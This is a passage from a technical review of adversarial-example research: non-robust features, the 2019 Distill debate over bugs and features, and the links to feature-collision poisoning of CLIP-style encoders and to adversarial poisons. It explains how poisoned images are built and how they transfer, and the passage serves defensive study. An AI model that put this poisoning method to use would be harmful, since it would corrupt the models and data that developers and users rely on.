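The rule that uses both inputs is right 99.6% of the time. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, its accuracy falls to about 2%, while a rule that uses only A is still right 82% of the time. The definitions use correlation with the label, which the attack changes from 0.93 to −0.93 for B but only from 0.71 to 0.64 for A.

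The example also contains a near-collision. If the score is treated as a one-number embedding, the two class means are at 7.25 and −7.25, a gap of 14.5. Moving B by 0.1 covers 12.5 of that and leaves a residual distance of 2, or 0.14 of the original gap. Moving it by 0.116 would close the gap. Maximizing accuracy has thus produced the kind of encoder in which, by the algebra for linear encoders, small input changes can cause collisions.

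Ilyas and colleagues describe the vulnerability as a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker's budget limits the raw size of the input change, ‖δ‖₂. The classification rule follows the Mahalanobis distance (squared, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which measures a change relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in A but five standard deviations in B.

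Their theorem puts a number on the mismatch. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss minus C‖δ‖², where C sets how heavily the size of the change counts. (The published statement omits the square, but the proof uses it.) If every variance exceeds 1/C, the attack raises the average loss, apart from a constant factor, by

Σ_i ( Cσ_i² / (Cσ_i² − 1) )² − d.

For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal, because the two distances then differ only by a constant factor. With C = 2, the increase is 6 when the variances are 1 and 1, and about 36 when they are 1.4 and 0.6. Nearly all of the increase in the second case comes from the direction with the smaller variance.

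The loss in this theorem measures how well the fitted distributions describe the data, and the class means do not appear in the formula. A narrow direction therefore counts as vulnerable even if the two classes do not differ along it. The theorem is about sensitivity, and usefulness enters only through μ in the classification rule.

Adversarial training reduces the mismatch. For small budgets, and with a slight relaxation of the problem, Ilyas and colleagues showed that the learned covariance becomes

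Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ rises from zero as the budget grows. The effect is to treat narrow directions as if they were wider. If 1/λ is 0.01, the weights in the example become 0.98 and 4.1, and moving B by 0.1 lowers the score at the positive mean from 1.19 to 0.78, which is still on the correct side. The price is that accuracy on unperturbed inputs drops from 99.6% to 89%.

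Results from Gaussian tasks may not carry over to real images, which are not Gaussian. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a simple Gaussian task on which a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even if an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed its training data. This does not happen with CIFAR-10. In a less restricted setting, Li and Li (2024) proved in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* that adversarial training of a two-layer convolutional network on structured data strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses that of non-robust ones. But neither kind of proof can establish that photographs contain useful, non-robust features.

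### Training on perturbations alone

Ilyas and colleagues trained new models on images in which the perturbation was the only good clue to the label. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom and colleagues explain the reasoning by describing two possible worlds. In one, a network is sensitive to a meaningless direction, which is a bug, and a second network trained on perturbations along that direction would fail on ordinary photographs. In the other, the first network relies on the direction because it predicts the class, so the second network can learn from it too.

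The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. For the random-label dataset, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a random target class. They then searched for a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier assign that class, and stored the perturbed image with the target as its label, so the labels look random to a person. They limited the total length of the perturbation to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Either limit, spread evenly, is about 2/255 per value (assuming the usual 224 by 224 pixels for ImageNet).

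Random targets ensure that an image's original content does not predict its label, but the perturbation might still slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. Gabriel Goh later measured this leakage. The deterministic-label dataset closes this loophole by giving every image of a class the same wrong target, the next class on the list, so that all cats, for example, might be labeled "deer." A model can now learn the labels from what is visible, but it would then call cats deer on the original test set, where only what it learned from the perturbations leads to correct answers.

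New models trained on these datasets had the following accuracies on the original, unmodified test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic-label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. Restricted ImageNet is less balanced. Dogs make up 118 of its 203 original ImageNet classes, so a model that always predicted "dog" could score about 58%. But the labels do little to encourage that, because "dog" is assigned to only about a ninth of the images in the random-label set, and only to images from a single, much smaller class in the deterministic set.

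The deterministic result for CIFAR-10 is the most telling. The model gave the correct class for 43.7% of the test images and the label that their visible class had carried in training for only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the faint perturbations than from the visible objects. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained classifier as a control, the model gave the correct class for only 5.8% of the images and the misleading label for 65.5%. The same control cut the random-label accuracy to 25.2%, which is still above chance and may reflect leakage.

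The experiment shows that the perturbations contained information about real classes, but these percentages do not measure how much an ordinary classifier relies on non-robust features. The search pushed those features as far toward the target as the budget allowed, so they may have been stronger and more consistent than in natural photographs.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples are purely an effect of overfitting, since patterns that arise by chance in one training set should not help on new images. Ilyas and colleagues also argued that high dimension cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on images with just as many pixels. They did not claim that every adversarial example comes from useful features, and Engstrom and colleagues accept that some come from bugs, as Preetum Nakkiran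 demonstrated by constructing them.

### Filtering the features out

If ordinary models are fragile because their data contain non-robust features, then removing the features from the data should make them sturdier. Ilyas and colleagues could not edit features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image x, they started from another training image x₀, chosen at random, and changed it to minimize

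‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂,

where g(x) is the network's representation of x in the layer just before the class scores. They stored the result x_r with the label of x. Features that the network uses should now match x, while the others should stay roughly as they were in x₀ and so say nothing about the label. The second half of that is an assumption, because there was no way to check every feature the network does not use.

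The result is the robust dataset. The non-robust dataset comes from the same procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. Ilyas and colleagues then trained new CIFAR-10 models on each in the ordinary way and attacked them with perturbations of length 0.25 and 0.5:

| Training | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
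| Original data, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset thus produced a partly robust model. Because the network design and training algorithm were both ordinary, this counts against blaming adversarial examples on them alone. But the model lacked much of the filter's robustness. In a similar test, a model trained on the robust dataset withstood attacks of length 0.25 on 77% of its training images, 62% of new images that had gone through the same filter and 48% of ordinary test images.

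Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new model had a different architecture, which rules out the explanation that the datasets encode a copy of the first network's weights. Eric Wallace made a related suggestion, that the new model distills the old one's behavior, which is harder to distinguish from the feature explanation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that distilling features was exactly what they had in mind.

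### Why perturbations transfer

In the first artificial task, every accurate classifier must use the weak inputs, so a perturbation that reverses them fools all such classifiers, even if they learned from separate samples. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that this might explain transfer. It would also explain what linearity could not in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with separate halves of MNIST, because both halves contain the same faint but predictive patterns.

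Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea on five architectures. If an architecture readily learns the non-robust features of a particular ResNet-50, then a model of that architecture should do well after training on the deterministic-label set made with that ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 should also easily fool ordinary models of that architecture. The architectures that did better after training on this set were more susceptible to the transferred examples.

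They found the same pattern when they counted a transferred example as a success only if the second model chose the intended class. This stricter test is the one that matters for poisons, and the altered pictures of Sabour and colleagues usually failed it.

This is only a correlation across five architectures, though. An architecture might do well on both measures because it resembles a ResNet-50 in some way unrelated to the data. Nakkiran's perturbations, which were designed not to transfer, add a sixth case. A model could not learn to classify from them, and Engstrom and colleagues found that this result fell on the same trend line.

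Whether models share a vulnerability also depends on which features each one learns. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes training data on which two accurate models were vulnerable to different small perturbations, so fooling both required combining the perturbations. Robust features can also carry over between models. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), adversarial examples made with a robust classifier transfer better than those made with an ordinary one.

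### A dataset of collisions

The non-robust dataset is made in nearly the same way as a feature-collision poison. Both methods start with one image and change it until a network represents it like another image, though it still looks mostly like the starting image.

| | Non-robust dataset | Poison |
|---|---|---|
| Image that a person sees | x₀, chosen at random | x_d, the lighthouse |
| Image whose representation the search matches | x | x_o, the windmill |
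| Limit on the change | Valid pixel values only | A strict budget, such as 8/255 per value |
| Label or text | Fits the hidden image | Fits the visible image |

The model trained on the non-robust dataset reached 87.7% accuracy on unmodified test images. The collisions therefore contained patterns common to ordinary images of the hidden class, since the model would have learned little about other members of the class if the search had copied only quirks of the one image it was matching. A poison needs such patterns to affect windmills that the attacker has never seen.

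The first of two differences is the pixel budget. The search for the non-robust dataset had no limit on how far it could move from x₀. The resulting images still resembled x₀, but they may not have met a limit of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, narrows this gap by running the same search on ImageNet classifiers with a limit on the length of the perturbation. With ordinary networks, the search could consistently get close to the target's representation without moving far from the starting image.

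The labels also differ. In the dataset, an image with a hidden windmill would be labeled "windmill," so a model that learns from the hidden pattern gets better at recognizing windmills. A poison pairs the same pattern with a sentence about a lighthouse, so learning from it makes the model worse. But any trace of the visible lighthouse that survives in the poison's embedding also predicts that sentence, whereas the visible content in the dataset is random and predicts nothing. The model may learn from that trace without changing how it describes windmills. How strongly it learns from the hidden windmill therefore depends on how little of the lighthouse remains, which poisoning experiments can test better than these datasets can.

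### What to expect from CLIP-style encoders

CLIP appeared two years after these experiments, so applying their results to CLIP-style encoders is an extrapolation. The argument fits CLIP's training loss well, however, because the loss rewards any pattern that helps match an image with its own caption. Captions also distinguish images more finely than ten class names do, so more patterns are useful. If the argument holds, a CLIP-style encoder should have learned many brittle features, and collisions should be easy to produce.

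Perfect collisions are less certain, because the search has to match a whole embedding. If an encoder outputs A and 125·B as separate numbers instead of adding them, a change in B can match the second number, but the class means still differ by 2 in the first, and only a large change in A will remove that difference. If an encoder represents a lighthouse partly by robust features such as its outline, a small perturbation should leave some distance between the embeddings.

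Easy collisions would not by themselves confirm the account, because they might have a geometric explanation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) proposed one in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and tested it on CLIP. Starting from random noise, they searched for images with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to a given text, about twice what ordinary photographs reach with a simple description. The images they found varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions. They concluded that such images fill nearly all of image space, so every image is close to one that CLIP would match to the text. The number of dimensions was about the same for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom," although no photograph shows the gibberish and no feature can be useful for recognizing it. Brittle features of real concepts might combine to match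 the gibberish, but the search doesn't seem to need a meaningful target. However, the random starting points inflate the number of dimensions, since images that begin as independent noise and move only a little remain varied.

If the feature account is right, two encoders trained on similar photographs and captions should pick up many of the same brittle features, including ones for the same concepts. Differences in data, architecture and image resolution would reduce this overlap, but a poison made with one encoder should still often carry some of its hidden concept into the other. This fits the partial transfer that Xu and colleagues observed. However, a finding by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* gives a reason to doubt the account. Non-robust features from ordinary classifiers were far less useful to models that learned without labels, including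 by a contrastive method related to CLIP's.

If brittle features improve predictions, training an encoder to predict captions more accurately should not make it rely on them less. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifiers are the most fragile. This trade-off is not inevitable, since Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training does not find it. In both cases, the remedy is to change what training rewards.

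Adversarial training made feature collisions much harder to produce in the ImageNet classifiers of *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. The search could not closely match the target's representation until it was allowed to change the starting image by much more than the network had been trained to withstand. When the change was unlimited, the resulting image looked like the target. To match a windmill's representation, a photo of a lighthouse would therefore have to be changed until it looked like a windmill, and a person checking the data would notice.

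Adversarial training has so far reduced the problem without removing it. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that the images confidently assigned to each class varied in fewer dimensions when the classifier was more robust. For the most robust classifiers, these images still varied in about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Most of the images the researchers generated looked like noise, and only a few classes in the most robust networks produced recognizable animals.

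## 2019: objections from bugs, leakage and distillation

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on work by Ilyas and colleagues, with replies to each. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were skeptical at first. Both independently rebuilt the mislabeled datasets and found that models trained on them worked on ordinary test images. No replication attempt failed, so the debate was about why the experiments worked.

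Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer largely accepted the result. They saw non-robust features as one case of the familiar problem of models relying on superficial correlations, and urged researchers to look beyond tiny perturbations. One of their examples was a model that learns to classify photographs from their finest detail alone. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this detail as another useful pattern that people cannot interpret. Because the detail was already in the photographs, the example also eases a doubt about the mislabeled datasets, in which a search had amplified the faint patterns.

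### Perturbations that fool only one model

PGD follows the gradient toward a target class, and it may pick up real features of that class on the way. Airplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so a search that turns a dog into an airplane may make the picture slightly bluer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to keep such features out by minimizing a different quantity:

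L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y).

The first term is the loss of the attacked model f on the target class t, which is low when f gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. The second is the average loss on the true class y of ten other models f_i, which have the same design as f but started from different random weights. The total is low only if f is wrong while the other ten are right. A real feature of airplanes would presumably sway the other ten too, so the search has to find something peculiar to f.

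Nakkiran used ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. He measured how often a perturbed image made a newly trained model that was not in the group of ten choose the same target class. He then repeated the deterministic-label experiment, in which each image is labeled as the next class on the list, and tested the retrained model on ordinary images.

| Budget and method | Fools the attacked model | Fools a new model | Retrained model gives true label | Retrained model gives shifted label |
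|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per value, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| 8/255 per value, Nakkiran's loss | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Length 2.5, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Length 2.5, Nakkiran's loss | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Bugs are therefore easy to find, since nearly every image has a perturbation that fools one model and almost no other. A new model trained on images with such perturbations learns nothing from them about the target class. The retrained model's 2.5% accuracy is well below the 10% that guessing would give because the model learned from the visible objects and labeled cats as deer.

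*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a version with random labels, in which the retrained model scored 11.3%, about the same as guessing. The visible class does not predict the label in this version, so it cannot compete with the perturbation. This addresses the objection that the second term of the loss also strengthens the features of the visible class, which could drown out whatever the perturbation contains.

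Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist but replied that fixing them would not remove the useful features or the vulnerability that comes with them. That is a fair answer to Nakkiran's title, but a more modest thesis than the original paper's title suggests.

Another part of their reply is weaker. They argued that if PGD added only a small amount of real features, a model trained on the deterministic-label set should still learn mainly from the visible objects, whereas their model had learned mainly from the perturbations (43.7% against 16.2%). But in Nakkiran's PGD run with a budget of 8/255, the model learned mainly from the visible objects (40.4% against 23.7%). Its 23.7% accuracy on the true labels still needs an explanation, since a model that learned only the shifted labels would do worse than chance on the true ones. Which kind of feature dominates seems to depend on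 the details of the attack and training.

The difference between bugs and features may hardly matter to an attacker who knows the victim's encoder. If a frozen encoder gives a lighthouse photograph the embedding of a windmill, the language model receives that embedding whether the perturbation used a pattern found in real windmills or a quirk of the encoder. The difference matters when the victim uses another encoder or trains this one further, because Nakkiran's results suggest that a collision built on quirks would then fail.

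### Vulnerability without a brittle pattern

Nakkiran's second example uses synthetic images instead of photographs. Each image starts all white (every pixel is +1) or all black (every pixel is −1), and then each pixel value shifts at random by up to 0.1. The label gives the color but is wrong 10% of the time. No fragile pattern separates the two classes. A rule that checks the average brightness identifies the color correctly even if an attacker changes every pixel value by almost 0.9.

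He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each value by 0.01, a little over 1/255 of the range, was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data and became fragile later, while it was memorizing about a thousand wrong labels.

Part of the reason is that two white squares never differ by more than 0.2 in any value. Once a network has memorized one white training square as "black", an attacker can make it misclassify any other white square by changing each value by at most 0.2 to match the memorized square.

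Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a general version of this. Suppose a share η of the labels is wrong at random, a classifier fits every training label, and N balls of radius ρ/2 are enough to cover all possible images. If the training set has at least

(8N/η) · log(2N/δ)

images, then with probability 1 − δ an attacker with budget ρ can cause an error on at least a quarter of all images. With that many examples, enough of the balls contain a mislabeled one, and everything else in the same ball is within reach of it.

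For the squares and a budget of 0.2, two balls suffice, one for each color. (When the budget limits each value separately, a "ball" is a cube.) With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 960 images, and Nakkiran had 10,000. But for a budget of 0.01, N is roughly 10 to the power of 4,000, so the theorem does not explain the fragility he observed. Paleka and Sanyal found a similar gap for handwritten digits. They also proved that the bound cannot be improved much without further assumptions, and concluded that the way networks learn must amplify the effect of wrong labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) attributes some of the problem to the representation. With the right representation, a classifier could not fit the wrong labels, and the best possible classifier would be both accurate and robust.

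Engstrom and colleagues accepted the squares as a neat demonstration of a bug. They added that ordinary networks stay robust on this data without label noise or overfitting, so the data still contribute to the vulnerability.

Internet captions are also often wrong, and a CLIP-style encoder that memorized them might acquire flaws of this sort. It is unclear how much such an encoder memorizes. Human errors may also do less damage than random ones, since in Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, human labeling errors harmed robustness less than random errors at the same rate. Flaws from memorized captions would make collisions easier to produce in one encoder, but they would give little reason to expect the same collision in another unless both had memorized the same captions in much the same way.

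### Faint traces of robust features

Goh examined whether the mislabeled datasets contain only non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate how robust features can leak in, using a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that a perturbation can shift by up to 0.1. In the random-label dataset, half the pictures labeled "cat" show cats and half show dogs. The perturbation shifts all of them toward "cat", so the feature takes the values 1.1 and −0.9, which average 0.1. For pictures labeled "dog", the average is −0.1. A model can learn the robust feature from this small difference.

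In a deterministic-label dataset where every picture labeled "cat" shows a dog, the feature is −0.9 for all of them and still points to the wrong class.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leakage using the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Because the features are linear, he could calculate the most that any perturbation of length 0.25 could change them, and so certify that they are robust. He then trained a linear classifier on these features alone. It scored 23.5% on ordinary test images after training on the random-label dataset and 6.81% after training on the deterministic one. The second score is below chance, as expected if the robust features point to the wrong class.

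Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which does not match the original paper. Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for the random-label version of CIFAR-10, and Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% when they repeated the experiment. The 88% is probably the 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet in the next column of the same table, though it might be the 87.7% for the non-robust dataset, a different CIFAR-10 experiment. Goh's other total, 44%, is correct. The error makes the leakage look smaller than it is, because 23.5 is 27% of 88 but 37% of 63.3. Neither percentage is a true share, though, because guessing gives 10% and the accuracies a model gets from different features can't simply be added together.

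Goh stresses that the 23.5% is a lower bound, since a deep network might extract more from robust features than ten linear features capture. But Ilyas and colleagues' control with an adversarially trained classifier gave similar results (25.2% and 5.8%). The random-label result therefore overstates what non-robust features can do alone. The deterministic result still holds, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of it.

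Leakage is a poor explanation for collisions. In the cat and dog example, the budget allows the robust feature to move by 0.1, while the classes are 2 apart. An equally faint trace of a windmill's outline in a lighthouse photograph would not move the photograph's embedding most of the way to a windmill's.

### A useful feature with a useless part

The formal definition also admits features that are predictive because of one part and fragile because of another. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked this out for linear features, which have the form f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x. For perturbations of length up to ε, the correlation that survives the worst attack is

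E[ y·f(x) ] − ε‖a‖₂/s.

The first term is the feature's usefulness. The second is large when the weights are large but the images hardly vary along them.

Suppose a robust feature r has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and measures a unit direction along which images have a standard deviation of 10. With ε = 0.5, its correlation under attack is 0.8 − 0.5/10 = 0.75. A second feature u, unrelated to both the label and r, measures a perpendicular unit direction with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Its correlation under attack is 0 − 0.5/0.1 = −5. The combination (r + u)/√2 is useful because it has a correlation of 0.57 with the label, all of which comes from r. It is also non-robust because its correlation falls to −2.97 under attack, and nearly all of that drop comes from u.

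Goh also looked for real examples by plotting the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. No single direction was both useful and fragile. Fine-grained directions were more fragile than coarse ones but also less useful. The only legitimate way he could build a useful, fragile feature was to add up many weak ones, as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues.

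Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that the deterministic-label experiment rules out such mixtures. If an attack on a mixture flipped only u, the images would keep their original r but carry the wrong label. A model trained on them would learn to use r backward and fail on ordinary images, but the actual models did much better. Goh agreed that the experiment separates the two cases, and said that finding a definition that also separates them was an open problem.

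The numbers in an embedding may well be mixtures of this kind. If so, a perturbation could match a windmill's embedding using only the useless parts, and the image would contain nothing that other encoders associate with windmills.

### Learning from wrong labels alone

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then used it to label all 50,000 unperturbed training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with the incorrect labels it had given them. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

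Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its outputs. A trained model's mistakes are not random, so they convey information about how it classifies. In another experiment, Wallace had a digit classifier assign digits to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new model trained only on the clothing with these labels then classified 91% of real handwritten digits correctly.

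A two-dimensional example is harder to explain with the feature account. Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, trained a small network to fit them all, and made adversarial examples from the points. A second network, trained only on those examples with their wrong labels, recovered the original label of 23 of the 32 points. No useful features predict random labels, so whatever the second network learned was about the first network. The evidence is slight, though, because coin flips would do as well about 1% of the time and the test used the original points rather than new ones.

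Engstrom and colleagues replied that one can recover a linear classifier from relatively few points that it has labeled, but not necessarily a deep network. They also argued that the models in Wallace's experiments with mislabeled images were learning features. A half-trained model might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a meadow "frog". A new model trained on its labels could learn the same association, which is useful on real test images. That seems right, but a green background is hardly a brittle feature. Wallace's result establishes that a model can learn from labels that look entirely wrong without relying on anything fragile.

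However, his mechanism does not apply to the deterministic-label dataset. It relies on the information in which photographs received which wrong labels, but in that dataset the label depends only on the picture's visible class, regardless of the first model's output. The labels alone therefore carry no information about that model.

The strongest part of the reply uses Nakkiran's dataset. The attacked model assigned the intended class to 98.6% of his perturbed images and to 99.6% of the ordinary PGD images, so both sets reflect its behavior almost equally well. If a new model learned only by imitating the attacked one, both sets should have taught it to classify, but only the PGD images did.

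### Is the definition empty?

In a footnote, Nakkiran called the formal definition of non-robust features vacuous, because every set of images has such features. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural images and differs elsewhere.

For example, let f be +1 for white squares and −1 for black ones. Let f′ be the same, except that its sign flips if any pixel value lies outside the ranges in the data, 0.9 to 1.1 and −1.1 to −0.9. The two functions are identical on every square in the data, so they are equally useful. But each square has 3,072 values, and at least one is almost always within 0.001 of the edge of its range. Pushing that value over the edge reverses f′. By the definition, f′ is therefore a useful, non-robust feature, although nothing about the squares is fragile.

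The objection applies to collisions. Any score computed from an encoder's embedding that is high for windmills and low for lighthouses is useful if the encoder can tell the two apart. If collisions in both directions can reverse the score within the budget, its correlation under attack is negative and it counts as non-robust. This is true whether the collisions exploit a pattern found in real windmills, a memorized caption or an accident of the weights. So explaining collisions by saying that the encoder has non-robust features, in the formal sense, only restates that collisions are possible.

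Beyond their definition, Ilyas and colleagues hypothesize that the perturbation contains patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class. If so, a new model trained on the perturbed images should learn something about real members of that class, and a separately trained model should tend to make the attacker's intended mistake. Both predictions failed for Nakkiran's perturbations. The corresponding test for collisions needs a second encoder. An attack tested on the encoder it was made with passes through the same embeddings, so its success there does not show whether it relies on a real pattern or a quirk of that encoder.

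### How often each kind occurs

Nakkiran concluded that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well." Later measurements support both claims and found that the balance between features and bugs depends on the budget.

Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and ran each successful adversarial example through four more models, identical except for their random starting weights. They measured how much the perturbation changed the four models' average output, as a share of the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the average output hardly changed, which suggests a bug. A score of 1 means that it changed as much as it typically would if the image were replaced with one from the target class.

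The table shows the share of successful examples that scored below 0.05 for ordinary training and for sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favors weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Budget per value | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Bugs often need smaller perturbations than features do, so they are common when the perturbation budget is small. But at 8/255, the budget for Xu and colleagues' poisons, PGD almost always found perturbations that also affected the other models.

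The four models shared a design and a training set with the one under attack, so a quirk common to all such networks would count as a feature here. Crawford and colleagues also think the two kinds lie on a continuum. But they got a similar result from a separate test, in which they altered perturbed images with the random crops, flips, rotations and color changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95% of the time, while 86% of the non-transferable ones reverted to the original label.

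These attacks targeted a single label. A collision has to match every number in an embedding, so the search for one may use quirks that a label attack doesn't need.

Training with SAM removed most of the bugs at small perturbation budgets, but the smallest perturbation that affected features shared with other models stayed at about 3/255 per value on average. Adversarial training raised that minimum to about 13/255. If CLIP-style encoders behave similarly, smoother training would remove some of the collisions that work on only one encoder but do little against those that transfer.

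## 2019 to 2022: why models learn the hidden concept from perturbed images

In the mislabeled datasets of 2019, each label matched the hidden pattern in an image, whereas a poison's label or text matches what a person sees. In an addendum to his comment, Nakkiran pointed out that results for the first kind of labeling carry over to the second, because training does not depend on what the classes are called. Renaming the labels consistently throughout a training set produces the same network with its outputs renamed.

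In the deterministic-label dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, a cat perturbed toward "deer" is labeled "deer". A model trained on such images correctly classified 43.7% of ordinary test images, so it often recognized real deer. If every label were replaced with the class before it on the list, "deer" would become "cat". The perturbed cat would then be labeled "cat", and a person checking the data would find nothing wrong. Because the images are unchanged, only the names of the model's outputs would change. The model would call real deer "cat" wherever it had called them "deer", and it would give 43.7% of test images the label of the class before their true one.

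In the same experiment, the original model gave 16.2% of test images the label that their visible class had carried in training. The renaming makes that label the correct one, so the poisoned model is right only 16.2% of the time. Nakkiran derived his result without training a new model, but the derivation holds for any training procedure that treats all classes alike. He expected the method to work for any other rearrangement of the labels.

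The poison works the same way, with a lighthouse in place of the cat and a windmill in place of the deer. The argument also eases a doubt about the non-robust dataset, where the model might have learned the hidden pattern only because the visible content did not predict the label. Here the visible cat predicts the label perfectly, and the model still learned more from the perturbation.

Nakkiran's setup only partly matches feature-collision poisoning. The attacker perturbs every training image, the model learns its own encoder from scratch, and the perturbation targets a class instead of the embedding of one photograph.

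### Testing the poisoned version

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, ran the experiment that Nakkiran had derived on paper. They trained an ordinary classifier, used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to make it misclassify every training image, and left the correct labels in place. Then they trained new networks from scratch on the result. In one version the search could aim for any wrong class. In the other, every image of a class moved toward the same wrong class, three places down the list. The new networks had these accuracies on ordinary test images:

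| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Perturbed toward any wrong class | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Perturbed toward one fixed wrong class | 7.25% | 1.45% |

Random noise of the same size as the poison perturbations left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 90.52%. The networks fitted 99.99% of the perturbed images, so the poisons did not prevent learning. But a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images classified only about 6% of the same images correctly once the perturbations were removed.

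The errors were what we would expect from the renaming argument. A network trained on dog images perturbed toward "cat" classified real cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the correct labels with those the first classifier had assigned to the perturbed images, accuracy rose from 6.25% to as much as 79%.

Part of that recovery may not come from features, because the labels also carry information about how the first classifier behaves (Eric Wallace's point about distillation). As a control, Fowl and colleagues trained a network on photographs of house numbers labeled with the CIFAR-10 classifier's predictions. It reached 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is far below 79%, as they stressed, but three times what guessing would give.

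Another of their experiments is harder to explain without features. They took the version with fixed wrong classes, relabeled it to match the perturbations, and removed every photograph of a cat. The only images still labeled "cat" were airplanes perturbed toward "cat". A network trained on this set could still recognize ordinary cats. It failed on frogs, because the removed cat photographs were the ones perturbed toward "frog". It tended to classify frogs as "truck", the label on the perturbed frog photographs.

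Perturbations made with an adversarially trained classifier were weak poisons, and a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images still reached 82% accuracy. This also fits the non-robust features explanation, because such a classifier should have learned few non-robust features for the perturbation search to use.

The effect is much stronger than in Nakkiran's own results. Renaming the labels in his PGD run with the same budget gives a model that is right 40.4% of the time and chooses the shifted label 23.7% of the time. A likely reason is that his search took 10 steps, while Fowl and colleagues took 250 and found that accuracy fell steadily as they added steps. A longer search presumably makes the hidden pattern easier to learn than the visible object.

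This effect depends on perturbing nearly all the training images. When a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images were left unperturbed, accuracy was 88.2%, about the same as the 87.9% from training on that clean fifth alone, so the poisons barely helped or hurt. The correctly labeled deer in the clean fifth were apparently enough to stop the network from classifying deer as cats. An attack that adds only a few dozen poisons to a large dataset therefore can't rely on this mechanism alone.

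### Perturbations toward the correct class

In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) reversed the direction of the perturbation by strengthening the brittle patterns of the class an image already belonged to. They studied how this affects adversarial training.

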